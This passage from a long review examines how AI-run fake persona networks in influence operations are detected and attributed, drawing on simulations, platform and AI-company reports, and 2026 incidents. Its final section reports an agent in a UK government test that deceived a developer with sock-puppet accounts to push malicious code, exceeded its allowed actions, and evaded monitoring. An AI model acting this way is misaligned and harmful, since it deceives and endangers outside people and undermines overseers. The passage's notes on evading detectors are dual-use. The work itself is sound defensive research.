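The comparison also makes the hidden agents look unusually distinctive, because half of the ordinary agents opposed the candidate and only the hidden agents were told to promote the hashtag. Orlando and colleagues ran no detector, and all 50 agents used the same model. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents. They advise platforms to look at how accounts behave together, including whether they share the same content and quickly reinforce one another.

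IO Factory adds a chain of command. Its campaigns have ten phases, including designing a message, setting up accounts, relaying material through other accounts, amplifying it and adapting to the results. Olejnik and colleagues ran each of two main campaign designs 13 times and compared every run with a matching one without hidden accounts. The campaigns moved the simulated users' opinions 0.13 to 0.34 points further toward the target on a ten-point scale. A language model judged how persuasive each post was, so these figures don't estimate the effect on real people.

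The study doesn't show whether a detector would have found the campaigns. It reports a "coordinated posting score" of 1.000, with no variation, for the campaign runs but gives no comparable score for ordinary users or runs without a campaign. The simulation would still suit a detection test, since any network a detector flagged in a run without hidden accounts would be a false alarm. Researchers could also check whether accounts change their behavior together after the manager sends new instructions, as Moltbook agents did when the site changed its instruction files.

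### A contest with 108 operators

Each of these simulations contains only one hidden network at a time, so they can't show whether a detector would confuse one operator's personas with another's. By contrast, Capture the Narrative, a contest run by Vassar and colleagues, had 108 operators. Teams from 18 Australian universities spent four weeks trying to influence a fictional presidential election. Their bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60 percent of the site's content.

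The organizers assigned teams alternately to two candidates, so about 54 teams worked independently for each side. The records therefore include many accounts with the same goal but different operators, which the study by Orlando and colleagues lacked. If every team had used all 40 of its bots, the 4,320 bots would have formed about 9.3 million possible pairs, and 84,240 of those pairs, about 1 in 111, would have belonged to the same team. However, the organizers gave every team the same starter code, which could make unrelated bots behave alike.

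Nobody has reported using these records to test a detector, and the contest had no defending teams. The only evidence on detection comes from a survey of 69 students, in which 40 percent believed they could tell other teams' bots from the organizers' simulated citizens, 27 percent said they had difficulty, and 32 percent were neutral. Vassar and colleagues conclude that 59 percent were unable to tell them apart, but that figure includes the neutral answers, and no one checked whether the students who believed they could tell were right.

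Many of the bots might have been easy to catch because the scoring rewarded engagement. Seven of the 44 responses about strategy described a switch to spamming, and others described dividing bots into "attractors" that drew attention and "boosters" that amplified them. Repeated boosting within a team would leave a strong pattern in a coordination graph. A client who wanted to persuade voters quietly would have less reason to reward spamming or boosting.

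### How realistic the simulated accounts are

In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write 77,037 posts for 45,745 agents arguing about a fictional song contest. They compared the results with data from about 200 million X accounts, which included real bots and people.

| Average per post | Simulated bots | Real bots | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
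| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The simulated bots' posts were bland for an argument and contained almost no abusive words. Including an example of an abusive post in the prompt raised the rate of abusive words to about the real level. Examples also raised the number of negative and positive words, but only to 0.58 and 0.53 per post. The simulated accounts formed separate star-shaped clusters, whereas the human network was more intertwined. Adding some random interactions made the simulated network look more natural, but its measurements still differed from real ones.

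Ng and Carley used one small model with its randomness turned off, so a careful operator with a current model could probably do better. TeleTwin used a larger model and real examples, but a simple classifier still separated its posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. When real posts from earlier months replaced the simulated ones, the AUC was 0.66, so changes in the news explain only part of the difference. The simulated channels also reacted too weakly to events. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war in June 2025, the volume of real posts about the conflict reached 10.6 times the previous week's median, compared with 2.2 times in the simulation.

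Unrealistic accounts can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If the personas are too bland, a detector can score well by learning to recognize blandness. If the surrounding users are too alike, as in TeleTwin, a detector that would work on a real platform can fail.

Some unnatural traits may also appear in real AI-run accounts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), an earlier paper by Olejnik, found that AI personas kept the same views and rhetoric across conversations so consistently that the consistency could be a warning sign. It suggests asking a suspected persona about its biography in several threads and rephrasing questions to see whether its position shifts. However, Moltbook agents' posts matched their declared personas only weakly, so such consistency may depend on how operators set up their agents.

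### The missing test

A literature search found no study that applies a language-model linkage method, such as the one by Lermen and colleagues, directly to AI-run personas. Researchers have tended to treat account linkage and AI-run personas separately. Raszewski and De Kock, for example, distinguish linking human sockpuppets from detecting automated campaigns, but note that human-like text generation is blurring the distinction.

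Several studies come close. In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), a language model summarizes each simulated account's recent posts and labels the account benign or harmful, but it judges accounts one at a time. Chocron and colleagues trace agents to their owners with planted text, but don't link accounts by comparing their posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for shared operators among 27,270 Moltbook agents. Of these, 13.7 percent had at least one warning sign, such as duplicate posts or numbered versions of the same name, but the study had no list of owners to check against.

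*The Moltbook Illusion* examines four very active accounts that it attributes to a single operator. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. But each account's comments were less repetitive than the baseline, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. A method that looked for repetitive text might therefore have missed these accounts. They can't serve as a fully independent test, though, because their common control was inferred from their behavior.

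A direct test would need many operators whose identities the investigators don't know. Organizers could recruit 40 operators, ask each to run ten personas on a closed site, and withhold from the investigators the list of who runs which persona. Several operators should use the same model, and some should use different models for different personas. Some should work for the same fictional client without knowing about each other. The investigators could then find out whether their method detects a shared operator, a shared model, or a shared client.

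| Pair of accounts | What a high link score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Same operator, different models | The method may recognize the operator |
| Different operators, same model | The method may be recognizing the model |
| Different operators and models, same client | The method may be recognizing the campaign |
| A persona and a real person who writes with AI | The method could falsely accuse honest users |

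The real people would be volunteers who know about the experiment. Some would write without help, some would use AI to polish their posts, and some would ask a chatbot for arguments. Another group would campaign openly using shared talking points, as a nurses' union might.

The investigators would adapt the extract stage to look for traces of the operator, then compare the full linkage method with simpler tests of style, timing and coordination on the same accounts. They should set the method's thresholds using one group of operators and models and test it on another. Some operators should run only one persona, so that the test includes accounts with no match. In a later round, operators could learn how the detectors work and try to evade them, for example by posting less often.

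Scoring should count operators as well as pairs of accounts. Suppose one operator runs 100 personas and ten others run ten each. The large network contains 4,950 of the 5,400 true pairs, so a method that found only that network would have 92 percent recall by pairs but would have found only one of the 11 operators. One false link can also create many others. If it led investigators to merge two networks of ten personas, 100 of the 190 pairs they reported would be wrong.

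Counting by operator also shows how uncertain the results are. If the method found 32 of 40 networks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 65 to 90 percent, however many posts the personas had written. The Capture the Narrative records cover 108 teams and could support a somewhat more precise first test, but measuring the risk of false accusations would require adding records of honest human users.

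## Reports on real networks by platforms, AI companies and investigators

Nobody has run such a test, so the nearest evidence comes from real networks that were caught. Platforms, AI companies and commercial investigators described many of them in 2025 and 2026. Most of these reports give some idea of how much of the work was automated, what exposed the network, and why investigators attributed it to a particular operator.

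### Campaigns run by AI agents

The most automated cases come from the New York Times investigation of September 18, 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), groups in Iran, China and Israel altered freely downloadable Chinese models to get around safeguards and built agents with them. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted about politics and current events.

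The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. They posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and promoted criticism of the Republican Party, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). Nearly 80,000 people followed them, but the Times described the campaigns as relatively crude.

US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups. Neither newspaper's summary explains what first exposed the accounts or what evidence linked them to the two governments. Readers have to take the attribution on trust, as with most of the government attributions that Pamment and Smith reviewed.

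The Times attributed the Israeli campaigns to two private firms. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It used agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. Co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. He said the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success. He described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and said IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns."

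The operator confirmed that it controlled the network, which is rare, but the network's purpose remains in dispute. Posting on both sides of an election would fit an experiment, but it would also fit a firm building up credible accounts for later clients. Comparing the accounts could not show which explanation is right.

Buying accounts also weakens one of the best linkage signals, because a purchased account's sign-up date and first connection records come from the seller. An investigator who groups accounts by sign-up batch may therefore reconstruct the seller's stock, which could include accounts sold to unrelated customers. The supply of such accounts is large. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes they were probably being stored so that they would be older when used.

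### What Meta saw on Facebook and Instagram

One network in Meta's report appears to be all or part of the Iranian campaign described in the Times, because the numbers, targets and tactics match. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme pages, tagged real journalists and politicians to propose collaborations, and posted against the Republican Party. About 79,400 accounts followed them.

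If so, Meta and the US officials described it differently. Meta's summary mentions some AI-generated content but no agents. Elsewhere in the report, Meta writes that it had not yet seen hostile actors use agents "extensively at scale." Both descriptions can be accurate, since 35 accounts is not a large network. It's also possible that Meta couldn't detect the agents. A platform can see how an account connects and behaves, but an agent that uses an app much as a person would may leave little sign that it is controlling the account.

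Generative AI of some kind appeared in every influence network that Meta covered in the report. A year earlier, only the best-resourced operators had used it to produce content, and only occasionally. Meta describes three developments:

- **More complete personas.** Operators now combine AI-generated profile photos with videos of the same invented person, as well as biographies and research articles.
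- **Automated production.** An Israeli influence-for-hire business connected its accounts to an AI company's service and used it to write large numbers of comments that fit the posts they appeared under.
- **Usable video.** A Russian state-linked organization, ANO Dialog, produced videos whose characters matched the profile photos of its Armenian personas. Meta can still identify AI-generated video by forensic analysis in most of the cases it reviewed.

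The Israeli business called its method "Mother-Child." A few main accounts posed as local news sources, religious groups or activists, and clusters of automated accounts commented on their posts to make them look popular. Even if the comments were all different, the accounts still had to promote the same few pages, which a coordination graph would show. Meta doesn't name the business, but it probably isn't IntelEye, because Israel is not among the eight countries Meta lists as targets.

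Meta published short summaries of nine networks, and of several others linked to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation. The table shows what Meta disclosed about concealment and control. "Items removed" includes accounts, Pages and groups.

| Origin and target | Items removed | How the operators hid | Whom Meta linked to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain; France and seven African countries | 38 | Fake profiles, some apparently from account farms | Foreign freelancers, probably working for Russian individuals |
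| Israel; eight countries | 1,263 | Main accounts posed as local groups and news sources | Individuals in Israel, probably serving several clients |
| Iran; five African countries | 48 | Proxy connections and clean devices | Actors in Iran |
| Russia; Hungary | 10 | Proxy servers and Pages prepared months ahead | Individuals in Russia |
| Russia; mainly France | 24 | A false think tank with invented experts | Actors in Russia |
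| Ukraine and Bulgaria; ten countries | 88 | Invented journalists with their own accounts | A Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria |
| Russia; Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 41 | Phone numbers from the personas' supposed locations | Russian individuals, some previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency |
| Iran; mainly Azerbaijan | 118 | Separate staff and devices for each media brand | Azerbaijani individuals in Iran |
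| Iran; United States | 35 | Only US and Canadian connection addresses | Actors in Iran |

None of the nine summaries names an organization as the operator. Most give a country and refer to "actors" or "individuals" there, and none gives a formal confidence level. These are partial attributions at best. But Meta needs only evidence of deceptive behavior to remove a network.

Meta says it detects networks through behavior, technical indicators and network analysis, and it considers these signals difficult to mask entirely, even with AI. It rarely says which signal exposed which network, but some of its summaries contain hints. In the Hungarian case, the operators renamed several dormant Pages at the same time, just before the campaign began. In the Ukrainian and Bulgarian case, one cluster of accounts posted identical narratives in rapid succession. An agent system could easily avoid both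 mistakes.

The operators of the Azerbaijani network were more careful. They used separate staff and devices for each brand and limited each brand to a single subject, such as religion or criticism of the European Union, so investigators could not link the brands through shared infrastructure or shared targets. Meta still found the network. The operators had used clusters of fake accounts to boost their own brands, which may have helped, but Meta doesn't disclose what connected the brands to each other, so an outside researcher would not know how to repeat the work.

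Meta concludes from these cases that behavioral detection still works against operations that use AI. That is reasonable for the networks in the report, but Meta found most of them through behavioral detection, so the cases can't show how many other networks this approach missed.

### What AI companies saw in prompts

Meta found the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, after OpenAI shared information about it. The case shows that a model provider can learn a lot about an operation that hardly depends on AI. OpenAI found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website had been copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site.

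Users wrote their requests in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told the model to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One user had the model draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, then repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what the channels were doing. These requests linked the channels to a single user, even though the channels had different names, languages and audiences, and a researcher comparing their posts might have found little in common.

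Meta then found Instagram accounts for invented analysts, journalists and former government employees, with videos of people who don't exist. It also found about $6,400 of advertising, paid for mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. OpenAI couldn't see the accounts or the advertising in its own records. This is the best example so far of a model provider and a platform combining evidence from their separate records, although the law limits what they can share.

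Even together, they didn't name an organization behind the institute. According to Fortune (2026), the institute rejected the claim that it wasn't a legitimate think tank. Fortune also contacted one of the listed authors, who hadn't known that the site was using her name. Her reply supports the charge of false authorship but isn't evidence of who ran the site.

OpenAI disclosed two more operations in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, and called the Russian one "Dark Clark." Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of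 what the center published seems to have been these employees' own research. The campaign mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of its activity seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

The Russians used ChatGPT for some forgeries, including fake leaked documents, but mostly for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they had it write reports to a superior whom OpenAI couldn't identify. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it for campaign content. The reports described the center, which the operators appear to have controlled through an invented person called Mia Clark. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports also revealed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

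A linkage method that works from public posts would probably have failed here, though for a different reason than with invented voters. The center's researchers were real people with separate lives who wrote their own text, so a model comparing them would have correctly classified them as unrelated. Identifying them by name would have exposed people the operation had deceived. Only Mia Clark was a persona, and linking her to the Russians required the operators' own records or a mistake on their part.

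The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines," had seven invented authors and placed almost 100 articles in real publications. One author, "Ervin B. Hoskins," was supposedly a freelance writer. According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), a small Florida newspaper published his column on the war with Iran, and Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor ran similar pieces under his name. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI's account of the case also covers mass commenting and internal reports.

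Of these cases, Bogus Bylines was perhaps the best suited to a text-based linkage method. Its seven authors had almost 100 articles between them, about 14 each, and an opinion column contains far more text than a social media post. They also wrote about related subjects and approached similar outlets. But ChatGPT had edited the English, and Malik and Awan found that rewriting by a model makes unrelated people sound alike. An editor who compared Hoskins with the other six bylines would therefore also need to compare them with genuine freelancers who polish their work with ChatGPT. Nobody has published such a comparison.

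Earlier OpenAI cases are similar. In *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), users wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI could see from the requests that one party controlled those voices, which an outside researcher would have to infer. The company's June 2026 report also describes users who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

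According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic's September 2026 report includes nine influence cases from Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere. In some cases, groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to amplify one political view for a week. Anthropic says that a platform can detect an operation once posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see one "while the operation is still being built."

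Some of the work Anthropic saw did not involve personas. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state media outlet, used Claude to produce articles. Prompts like these can help identify the kind of institution a customer works for, which the text of a persona's posts seldom does. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common each kind of use is.

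### When no AI company can see the operation

OpenAI and Anthropic could collect their evidence only because the operators used hosted services. The agents in the Times investigation were built on downloadable models, which an operator can run without an AI company seeing any prompts or internal reports. Operators who have read about Dark Clark have a reason to move their office work to such models too.

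Linking accounts through public traces would then become more valuable, though no more accurate, because in some cases only the platform would have any other evidence.

Not all operators have moved to private models. The Israeli business in Meta's report used another company's AI service to write its comments, so that company may have had records of every request. Some operators have a reason to accept this risk, because hosted models are often more capable and don't require them to run their own servers.

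### PromptPasta and Doppelganger

Alethea, a company that sells tools for detecting online manipulation, conducted two investigations as an outsider, without a platform's or provider's records. It found strong signs of common control in the first but did not identify an operator, while in the second it named the operator with high confidence.

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that posted mostly in support of the second Trump administration. The name comes from "copypasta," text that people copy and paste across the internet. Here, a language model produced many variations on the same message. Posts about the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeatedly called her "honest" and "transparent" in different sentences. Alethea's software could easily match identical posts, but the variations made the wider network harder to detect.

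The accounts showed other signs of being fake. Most had been created in batches on the same dates, and Alethea found no news event large enough to explain the surges. Many used photos stolen from other people's profiles or from stock photography sites, and a few pairs of accounts shared a picture. They posted only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post. Together, they averaged about 390 posts a day, or roughly one per account.

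The posts also showed signs that nobody was checking them. Some misspelled Leavitt's first name or carried the hashtag "#Trump2021." One account posted an error message that Alethea reproduced word for word with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is fairly good evidence that Gemini wrote at least one account's posts. Alethea also prompted Gemini about the message and got the response that the text sounded like a Google model, but such a response adds little evidence.

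The network's accounts did not take consistent political positions. In May and June 2025, about 140 of them switched to posting about the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. When the Justice Department announced in July that it would not release a client list, some defended the decision while others attacked it. One account praised the television host Rachel Maddow and later criticized her. Alethea attributes these inconsistencies to the model following the news and other users' posts instead of a fixed script. As with the Disqus pairs that staged arguments, disagreement between accounts was not evidence of separate control. The episode also suggests that several accounts suddenly changing subject together may be better evidence of shared instructions than accounts sharing an opinion, as long as ordinary users aren't changing subject at the same time.

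This evidence did not identify the operator, and Alethea did not connect the network to any known actor, foreign or domestic. The accounts posted mainly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time, and rarely on weekends. That looks like office hours, but someone in another country could also choose those hours to suit American personas. The posts contained no links to other websites, so there were no linked domains or servers to trace.

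Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) covers a new wave of Doppelganger activity that targeted the US midterms, Israel's election and the 2027 French presidential race. More than 50 accounts posed as Israelis or French voters. Each posted once, in batches between October 7 and 9. More than 1,000 other accounts then shared those posts in popular, unrelated conversations. Many of the posts linked to fake articles on copies of three real news sites.

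| | PromptPasta | Doppelganger |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | At least 400 | More than 50 that wrote posts, more than 1,000 that spread them |
| Text available for comparison | Many varied replies | One short post from each writer, nothing from the others |
| Account creation | In batches on shared dates | Writers over two days; every sampled amplifier within 8.5 hours |
| Outside websites | None | 16 disposable domains leading to three cloned news sites |
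| Similarity to a known operation | None established | Four layers of tactics and infrastructure |
| Operator | Uncertain | Social Design Agency and Structura, with high confidence |

A language model that compares accounts' writing would have had almost no text to analyze in the Doppelganger case. The amplifier accounts added no text to what they shared, partly to evade keyword searches. Each one posted about every 14 minutes, which is unremarkable for an active user, but together they produced about 80 posts a minute. Each username consisted of a common first name and an American surname followed by four random characters.

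The web domains provided firmer evidence of common control. Somebody registered false addresses for the French newspapers Le Parisien and Le Point seven seconds apart on May 12, 2025, and one for Walla!, an Israeli news site, 90 minutes later. If two strangers had each registered a false French news site at a random time that day, the chance of their doing so within seven seconds of each other would be about 1 in 6,200. The disposable links also passed through the same cloaking page and redirect server before reaching the cloned sites.

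Alethea then compared the network with earlier Doppelganger activity to identify the operator. It found similarities in how the accounts spread posts, how links were routed, which news sites were copied and how domains were registered. The US Justice Department had already attributed Doppelganger to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, acting at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. The United States and the European Union had imposed sanctions, and leaked company documents listed France and Israel as standing targets.

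Alethea's high confidence therefore applies to the claim that this was a new wave of a known operation. The operators' names come from governments and leaked documents. Alethea might make the same attribution if a different operator copied Doppelganger closely enough. It acknowledges that commercial vendors sell parts of the method, including bulk accounts, redirect services and cloned sites. All four similarities together make a copy less likely, but Alethea doesn't estimate how likely one is.

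PromptPasta might have had an equally well-known operator. The network had no websites, and investigators had no earlier campaign to compare it with, so they could not trace its accounts to a name. A firm that starts a new network with new methods is just as hard to identify, at least until somebody attributes its first campaign.

Meta also tracks Doppelganger, and its findings support the general attribution but don't confirm Alethea's case. In 2022, Meta publicly linked the Social Design Agency to the operation. It also found that Doppelganger and a newer ANO Dialog network had used the same contractor, a connection that posts alone could not reveal. In late May 2026, Meta noticed that Doppelganger's advertising had resumed in France and Germany but dropped Israel as a target. By October, Alethea was finding posts about Israel on X. The operators may have changed their plans or divided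 the work between platforms, and a company that watches only its own service would struggle to tell which.

### Networks that nobody caught and methods that nobody published

Some networks come to light for reasons that have little to do with detection. Doublespeed, an American startup, used racks of smartphones to run at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts that promoted products, often without disclosing that they were advertisements. Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* reports that a hacker exposed the operation by breaking into the company's systems and taking control of more than 1,000 phones.

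The people searching for such networks don't claim to find most of them. Before Israel's election in October 2026, a police unit spent six months monitoring domestic campaigns and had two networks removed from X and Facebook. Turgeman (2026) reports in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* that investigators acknowledged they could identify only a small share of those responsible. They put stopping the activity ahead of naming the people behind it.

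Detection can also be slow. The operators of the Burke Institute registered its website in February 2025, and Fortune found nothing published there before that October. OpenAI's report came out about ten months later, in August 2026. The cloned news sites that Alethea found had existed for 17 months before their operators used them.

In principle, investigators could compare independent lists to estimate how many networks they miss. If a platform found 20 networks, an AI company found 10, and 4 were on both lists, a standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 10 / 4, or 50. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a network more likely to be on the other. Meta found the Burke network because OpenAI told it where to look, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. The method would also undercount networks that are hard for everyone to detect, which are probably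 the ones run most carefully.

The reports contain too little information to calculate precision. In its summaries, Meta doesn't say how many suspected networks its investigators examined and cleared. It shares technical indicators on GitHub, which help others search for the same operators but don't show how strong the original evidence was. OpenAI publishes examples of posts and describes the prompts, but outsiders can't inspect its customer records. Alethea gives more detail about timing and domains, yet it found the PromptPasta accounts partly with its own commercial software.

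Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Operators can learn what to change from a published detection rule, and prompts and connection records may contain the personal data of people who did nothing wrong. Because of the secrecy, researchers can't check which accounts belonged together, so they can use these cases as examples but not as a test set.

Takedowns make independent checking even harder. Alethea estimates that the October accounts produced 150,000 shares of the original posts. By October 10, after X had suspended many of the accounts, only about 38,000 of those shares were still visible. A researcher who started that day would have missed about three quarters of them.

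### Reach and persuasion

Follower count is the most commonly reported measure of reach, but it can be misleading. OpenAI described another operation's X account, which had 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014 under a different name, posted for three days, and then stayed silent until 2024. It had probably been taken over, so most of the followers may have come with it. The Israeli business in Meta's report had about 248,000 Instagram followers, but it also ran more than a thousand fake accounts to make its main accounts look popular.

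OpenAI grades operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far material spreads. It placed the Burke Institute at the lower end of level three, which means activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. Most of the institute's posts had few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI put the two October operations at levels four and five. OpenAI had not disrupted a level-five operation before.

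The higher ratings went to operations that relied on people to distribute their material. Newspaper editors published the Iranian articles, and unsuspecting employees did research for the Russians. In contrast, IntelEye's agents had little success by the company's own account, and the Doppelganger posts attracted little genuine engagement, though more than 1,000 accounts spread them. This fits what Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024), that AI could help operators write and translate more but not get the results in front of people in a way that seems credible.

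The Iranian campaign covered by the Times is a possible exception, because agents reportedly ran accounts with nearly 80,000 followers. Its meme pages may have attracted real people, but nobody has published a breakdown of their followers. These cases are too few, and were measured too differently, to establish that automation limits reach. But they suggest that the number of personas is a poor guide to an operation's importance, since seven invented journalists may have reached more readers than 1,000 commenting accounts.

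Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators. The Russians behind Dark Clark claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI also could not verify another operation's marketing claims that it used machine learning to find influential voices.

DiResta considers it unresolved whether any of these campaigns changed opinions. Counts of followers, shares and published articles measure exposure at best. To measure persuasion, researchers would need to know who saw the material and what those people believed before and after. Investigators who discover a network months into its work usually know neither.

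## Incidents in which agents' accounts had to be traced to an owner

The operators of those campaigns intended to create personas. In several incidents in 2026, however, an AI agent created fake accounts or attacked someone online without any clear instruction to do so. People then had to find out who owned the agent and who could stop it.

### Fake accounts in a UK government test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*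 (2026) states that the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took 17 of them, in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to an unrelated project on GitHub. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent argued with him from one account, then used a second to pose as another user who had checked the code. The agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the comment would seem independent, according to a summary of its reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026).

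The deception partly worked. Demir didn't realize that he was arguing with an AI agent, and he doubted his conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He then tested the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

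AISI discovered the accounts through its own network traffic. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. During that time, GitHub had suspended one of the agents' accounts, and an agent had appealed.

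AISI took longer to check the other runs. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages and began scanning about 40,000 older test samples for similar behavior. AISI published its first account on August 4, a week after the alert.

AISI traced the accounts quickly because it started with the agent's transcript, which recorded the accounts the agent had created. An investigator starting on GitHub would have had only usernames, some comments, and connection records that the agent had disguised. Linking the two accounts would still have helped Demir by showing him that he faced one opponent instead of two, but it would not have led him to AISI.

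Some accounts were also used in more than one run. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. A linkage method might correctly link an account to one organization without identifying which run posted a particular message. To identify the run, an investigator would need to match the posts to the transcripts.

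### Who held the logs, and what they showed

AISI, which held the transcripts of its runs, worked with GitHub, which held the account records, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. For the later analysis, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organization could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted versions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that they were also giving access to METR, an independent evaluator. GitHub users who had dealt with the accounts had to rely on what these organizations told them.

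The transcripts showed that nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI had given some runs the wrong instructions, which ruled out the intended solution. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that this made the task very hard or impossible to complete within the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs that had the instructions they needed, so the error doesn't fully explain what happened.

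It is less clear whether the agent recognized that its targets were real. During the test, it called them "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

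The agent had made two attribution mistakes of its own that human investigators could also make. It connected the maintainer to the exercise because the maintainer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. It also often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a configuration file for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues reject this inference because a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

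Logs help only if they are searched well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The scan missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case only in August, while preparing material for METR. That incident happened in January, so the evidence had been in the company's logs for about seven months.

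Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged and found no other case of similar severity. A model's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's incidents, because the model had given invalid reasons for thinking its actions were acceptable.

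### Who stood behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, kept a record of who owned each agent. In January 2026, the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected. The exposed data showed that the claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, or 88 agents per owner, according to *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University.

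Li's own count of owners is similar, at 18,651 X accounts in data that ran to February 10. But only 55,932 agents had posted or commented by then, about three per owner, so most registered agents had probably never written anything. There could also be fewer people than owner accounts. About 31 percent of the accounts had no followers, which might mean somebody created them just for Moltbook, and another 7 percent had usernames that looked automatically generated.

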